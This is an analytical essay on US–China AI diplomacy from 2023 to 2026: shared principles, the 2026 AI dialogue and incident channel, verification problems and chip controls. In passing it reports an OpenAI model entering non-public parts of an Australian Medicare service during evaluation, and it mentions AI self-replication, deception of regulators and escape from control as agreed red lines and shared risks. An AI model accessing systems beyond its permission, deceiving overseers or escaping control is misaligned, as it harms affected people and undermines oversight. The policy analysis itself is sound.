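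Even the result on weapons depends on the method. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked think tank, listed hazardous chemicals under illegal content in its safety benchmark, alongside gambling and pornography, and tested for forbidden text. Biden's order instead focused on how much a model adds to what an attacker could already find on the internet, weighed against the model's value for defence. A model that only repeated textbook chemistry might fail by the first method and pass by the second. But testers could settle this dispute about measurement without discussing politics.

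Other topics are harder to separate from values. The Qiushi essay contrasts the American and European focus on individual rights with developing countries' emphasis on the public interest and fair development. It argues that this difference is why countries draw different ethical red lines on autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the use of data, and why good intentions rarely turn into common rules. Participants in *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of AI ethics in different cultures, similarly complained that existing ethical frameworks build in local assumptions about harm and fairness. Disinformation is probably the hardest case for the Chinese argument, since one government may classify as disinformation what another regards as ordinary political speech.

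ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues think people exaggerate such differences. They point out that Chinese authorities banned 100 apps in 2019 for failing to protect personal data, contrary to the Western belief that China cares little about privacy. This correction is fair, but privacy was the only risk on which Siddiqui and colleagues found weak overlap, so misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation.

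### What the two sides mean by "safety"

*Anquan* means both safety and security, an ambiguity that does little harm in a declaration of principle but matters more when an agreement creates a duty. If both governments promised to report serious *anquan* incidents, American officials might expect to hear about models that escape from a test environment, while Chinese officials might also expect reports of model theft or large numbers of forbidden political posts. Each government could keep the promise as it understood it and accuse the other of breaking it.

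The risk categories that CCTV News compared in October 2026 differ in a similar way. The Chinese committee sorts risks by where they come from, whereas the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sorts them mainly by the kind of harm. A leak of personal data is a privacy risk under the American scheme, but its class under the Chinese one depends on whether the model or its user caused the leak. CCTV News also reports that Americans in Track II talks have often asked whether Chinese companies, experts and ordinary people worry about AI escaping control. The exchanges left the impression that the two sides held different positions. CCTV News partly blames the Western AI safety community, which it describes as an elite circle with few Chinese members.

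China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) mentions a bilateral AI glossary from the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. Negotiators can use the glossary to see where the two governments use terms differently, though it won't make them use the terms in the same way.

States could also set aside the disputed abstraction and agree on particulars, as Sunstein's disputants do. At a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that brings together scientists from China, the West and elsewhere, participants agreed on red lines that included autonomous replication and the deception of regulators. People can recognise that a model has copied itself to another server without agreeing on a definition of *anquan*. CCTV News wants the governments to be equally precise about incident reports by deciding which incidents count, how quickly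 to report them, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report.

Such lists go out of date because models keep acquiring abilities that nobody listed, which is why the Qiushi essay calls AI a moving target. The essay also gives an example of what happens without common definitions. In 2026, according to Qing Yuan, flaws in widely used open-source models damaged companies in dozens of countries, and incompatible rules on when and how to disclose such flaws delayed the response.

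### Relying on a rival

An agreement requires more trust when a party could gain more by cheating. If two governments promise to limit what their companies may train or release, one that secretly breaks the promise gains an advantage over the other. Each therefore wants a way to check the other's compliance before it signs. This is difficult with AI because a laboratory can copy and hide a model, and inspections that would expose a breach might also expose commercial and military secrets. A hotline requires less trust because a government that uses it in a crisis is protecting itself and loses little if the other government doesn't answer.

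American supporters of cooperation mostly propose agreements of the second sort. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Kyle Chan of Brookings says that reducing shared risks "does not require broad trust, strategic alignment, or compromise on national interests". He proposes nonbinding safety guidelines for advanced models, limited exchange of information about attempted misuse, and an emergency hotline. In Lia Zhu's *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026), Fred Teng, president of the America China Public Affairs Institute, says that such limited cooperation "is not a concession". But the political scientist Zhiqun Zhu, quoted in the same article, calls agreement on where and how to use AI "a tall order".

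Chan's guidelines need more trust than the hotline does. They are meant to stop attackers from choosing the country whose models have the weakest safeguards, so American companies that followed them would achieve little if Chinese companies did not. Each side could check compliance in released models by asking the other's models dangerous questions. Neither can do that with unreleased models or military systems, and Chan doubts that either government would accept binding limits on military AI.

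Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes that the two sides begin by regularly exchanging research and plans for assessing risk, without bargaining over them. They might then move on to red lines and restrictions on releasing models, but only once the exchanges had restored a minimum of trust. An article from CISS, the Tsinghua centre, proposes exercises in which both sides work through the same scenario, where one side's system fails in a way the other could misread. Under both proposals, cooperation would build trust, which would at least give the parties somewhere to start.

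Many in Beijing doubt even this much. China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, reports that Chinese observers often see formal cooperation on sensitive technology as more dangerous than useful when distrust is deep. They have some grounds for suspicion. The blog Geopolitechs reports that the Chinese delegation at the February 2025 Paris summit saw the Biden-era network of AI safety institutes as a way to standardise model testing within the West and keep China out. China had just founded its own counterpart, but the blog describes it as a loose network with no secretariat, so it was unclear who would carry out a joint test on the Chinese side. In November 2026, the Qiushi essay still listed joint risk assessment among the work that distrust had delayed.

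### Rivals in the room and reserved political systems

Zhou had an advantage at Bandung that today's negotiators lack, because the delegates could unite against colonial powers that were not in the room. China and the United States would have to unite against dangers that come largely from their own companies and armed forces, while competing to build the same technology. The Shanghai Communiqué is only a partial answer to this objection because the two countries, though rivals, were both worried about the Soviet Union.

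Terrorists and criminals who use AI are outsiders in the same sense, which may be why Chan and Xiao Qian both see countering them as a promising place to start. Sun Chenghao's phrase "co-risk bearers" extends the idea to AI systems that escape control. But a company in one of the two countries will probably have built any such system, and preventing its escape may mean slowing that company down. Military AI involves no outsider, because each government is preparing for a threat from the other.

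Castro and Teng prefer a Cold War precedent, as do Siddiqui and colleagues. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent unintended nuclear detonations even though they were aiming the weapons at each other. This precedent fits AI better than Bandung does, but it also suggests a limit to cooperation. Making warheads safer did not require either side to give up any of its strength. Governments can likewise share methods for testing and securing models while they race to build them, but an agreement to slow the race would require much more of them.

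Another objection is that a government may reserve its "political system" to escape criticism of how it uses AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues list uses that have caused mistrust, including the tracking of Uighur Muslims in China, and immigration control and criminal risk assessment in the United States. An agreement on biological weapons would not address any of these uses. *Cultural Differences as Excuses* (2020), a commentary on AI and human rights, raises this worry in its title but argues that a human rights approach to AI has to take cultural values into account.

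Zhou's rule doesn't forbid criticism, as the Shanghai Communiqué showed. The separate principle of non-interference protects Beijing from criticism, and the Qiushi essay restates it as every sovereign state's right to choose its own model of AI governance. Washington can take part in a joint test without accepting that principle. Its officials may still soften their criticism if they fear losing the next round of talks, and the people under surveillance are not represented at those talks.

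Some features of a political system also affect safety directly. A promise to report accidents does little good if local officials punish the engineers who reveal them, or if a company can hide them as trade secrets. The two governments can reserve their differences over censorship and corporate secrecy in general, but they still need to settle whether bad news about an AI system will reach the officials responsible for passing it on.

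## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, 2023–2026

Since 2023 the United States and China have backed several general statements on AI, and in 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to open a channel for reporting incidents. These agreements show that two rivals can agree on this much while disagreeing about most other things, but not that Zhou's formula led either of them to negotiate.

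### Statements of principle, 2023–2024

China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023. They accepted that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm, and promised to cooperate on identifying the risks. They also recognised that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws, which amounts to "reserving differences", although the declaration does not use the phrase. The declaration set no limits on any model and gave the signatories no way to check on one another.

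In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote. The American resolution, adopted in March, concerned safe and trustworthy AI. The Chinese resolution, adopted in July, concerned helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution. Both resolutions are non-binding and exclude military AI.

The two governments held their own talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they went badly. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, blame a mismatch between the delegations. Washington sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted from the risks of AI to politics and trade. To set differences aside, both governments evidently need to send people who can discuss the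 remaining subjects.

That November, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls this an agreement and suggests using it as a basis for official talks on military AI. MacCarthy and Schonander deny that it was a formal agreement. They argue that each government would have kept humans in control anyway, for its own reasons, and that the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it. Their description fits better, because neither leader gave anything up. The statement covers only the final decision. An AI system could still interpret the radar data or recommend the target, and neither side can inspect the other's command system to check whether one does.

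### From the Beijing summit to the first exchange

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) welcomed the summit for bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic talks.

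MacCarthy and Schonander explain the timing by an announcement from Anthropic on 7 April, not by diplomatic method. They call it the turning point for people who wanted to restart the talks. Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software. The company kept the model from the public and shared it with selected organisations so that they could secure their systems. None of them was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

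American experts then disagreed about what the talks should achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wanted agreements that would constrain China's AI development in return for modest constraints on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hoped for a crisis mechanism with red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both aims were too ambitious.

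The first exchange took place during trade talks in the United States on the weekend before Xi's state visit in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as saying it was held under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. It was the first AI dialogue in that setting, but the Geneva talks came earlier. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. A person involved on the Chinese side told CCTV News that time was very short, so the delegations mainly set out their attitudes and concerns and left specific issues for November.

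Because the exchange was held within the trade talks, the same delegations were also bargaining over tariffs, and either side could be tempted to offer a concession on one subject in return for one on the other. Under the formula, parties are meant to avoid this kind of linkage.

### Two names for one dialogue

Xi's visit from 23 to 25 September produced the dialogue and the incident channel. Each government published its own summary. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (IANS, 2026) contains the White House's wording, and *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) contains Beijing's.

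| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

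Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, so the American text, read literally, might cover only such systems. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) treats the term as Trump's name for AI. If both governments understand it that way, they have made the same agreement and each has kept its own term, which is the most harmless form of "seeking common ground while reserving differences". But the White House reported that Xi had accepted the American term, and Beijing's summary neither confirms nor disputes this. In the Shanghai Communiqué, by contrast, the two governments put their disagreements into the same document.

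The difference between "by" and "in" gives Washington slightly more flexibility. IANS interpreted the American date as a reference to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November. If that is right, the two sides could meet the date without a separate session of officials.

Neither summary defines what counts as an incident or limits what anyone may build. The Chinese summary lists AI seventh of eight results. It also records that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but does not link it to AI.

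The two governments disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". Beijing wants global governance through the United Nations. They can hold talks for now because neither has made accepting its view a condition of the talks.

Xi came closest to Zhou's reasoning in remarks about the US-China relationship as a whole, which he did not apply to AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026), he said at the US National Archives that the two countries have different social systems and development paths, but that their peoples share a wish for a better life.

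### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account of what the dialogue should do. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as saying that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Beijing's September summary does not mention testing before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

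Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a role for humans in military decisions. This would go further than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving more than one version of the rule. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

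The first version might forbid some weapons that the second would allow. Many warships, for example, carry guns that can fire at an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean that an officer approves each strike or only that somebody is watching a screen. Bessent also did not explain how either country would check the other's compliance, and satellite images cannot show whether an officer approved a strike.

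Bessent's interview also gives only the American account. The report of it cites no Chinese confirmation, so it doesn't show what Xi thinks he agreed to. The evidence for the September deal is stronger because both governments published matching terms.

It is unconfirmed whether the November round of the dialogue took place. As of 17 November, the governments had announced no separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the round as due in November, in a caption to Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). The article proposes that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

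### What the incident channel still lacks

The incident channel is the most practical agreement between the two governments. In 2024 Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, published a proposal for an "AI hotline" covering civilian and military systems, or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing hotlines. The governments have now accepted the principle, but they have not said publicly which incidents to report, who should receive the reports or what should happen next.

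A case from June 2026 shows why the first of these matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The American proposal for alerts about national security threats probably would not have called for Washington to tell Beijing. Yet the model could as easily have entered a Chinese system, and Chinese officials might want to know about this kind of behaviour whatever the target. Deciding which incidents warrant an alert is even harder because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

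Bessent wants each side to notify the other quickly. However, the channel as announced does not require companies to tell their own government anything, so a government may not have the information to pass on. AI Safety Connect, which has long lobbied for such a channel, told CCTV News that it was discussing a reporting system with Chinese and American colleagues. Under this system, laboratories in the two countries would talk to each other while coordinating with their governments. That could save hours in an emergency, but it would also require companies to admit their failures to foreign competitors.

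The two governments also need staff to answer messages sent through the channel. The Treasury and trade officials who negotiated it are not the obvious people to judge, at any hour, whether a cyber intrusion was a machine's mistake. The United States and the Soviet Union set up dedicated Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers under a 1987 agreement, and the American and Russian centers keep a line open around the clock. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, suggests these centers as a model, provided that the new channel avoids their limitations.

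Those centers worked with precise rules. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow had to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any long-range ballistic missile, and specify the launch area and expected impact area. Each could then watch for the launch to check whether the notice was accurate. When an AI system escapes control, there is no advance notice, and the other side may never see it happen.

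There is no public guidance on what a government should do when it receives an alert. In an article that EconoTimes summarises, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack a common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical event for an attack. An alert also helps only if the recipient believes it, and a government that had launched a cyberattack could use the same channel to call the attack an accident.

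Frequent use would make the messages easier to judge, because officials who had already compared notes on many small incidents would have some basis for assessing a new one. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends regular exchanges outside emergencies, limited to technical information and without enforceable commitments. Kyle Chan would begin with "selective sharing", in which the two sides exchange limited information about incidents of concern and can also discuss what is already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). If one side reported nothing under a voluntary system, the other could not easily tell whether it had had no incident or had hidden one.

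Another precedent is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces have discussed safety at sea since 1998. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw on it to argue that the two countries can sustain regular, narrow talks that benefit both. But China cancelled the talks in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. A dispute over Taiwan, the oldest of the reserved differences between the two countries, had stopped officers from discussing how to avoid collisions. The same could happen to a channel for AI incidents, most likely in a crisis, when both sides would need it most.

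### Chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new restrictions also cover data centres abroad where Chinese customers can rent computing power. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said the most advanced chip China could still buy, under licence, was the H200, from the second tier of Nvidia's range. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own chips.

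The restrictions did not stop the meeting. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators had predicted in July that Washington would tighten its controls despite the planned talks, and thought this would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. On the American side, McGuire wants controls tightened but kept out of the safety talks. MacCarthy and Schonander agree that the two subjects should be kept apart, and say Washington should not use the talks to hold back Chinese models either.

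Supporters of cooperation can see that week as an example of the formula working. The two governments discussed human control of weapons without settling their sharpest dispute over AI. CCTV News had argued in October that China and the United States could not resolve all their differences at once but could manage the most urgent risks first and build on that. Bessent made a similar point about the military understanding, which he insisted had "nothing to do with competition". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expects something short of cooperation but better than unrestrained competition.

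A less hopeful reading is that the disputes left aside determine how much the two sides can agree on. Bessent said that Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, the kind of misuse the dialogue is supposed to address, but the best defence he offered was for American laboratories to keep their lead. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings event covered by China Daily that arms control was not yet a suitable framework. He cited the two countries' different perceptions of risk and a lack of data, and thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

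The terms agreed so far fit this second reading better. Neither the dialogue nor the incident channel requires either country to slow down in the race that the chip controls are about. The race is also getting closer. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by China Daily, estimated that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3 percent on benchmark scores in October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Washington therefore has less room to be cautious without losing its lead than it had when the talks began.
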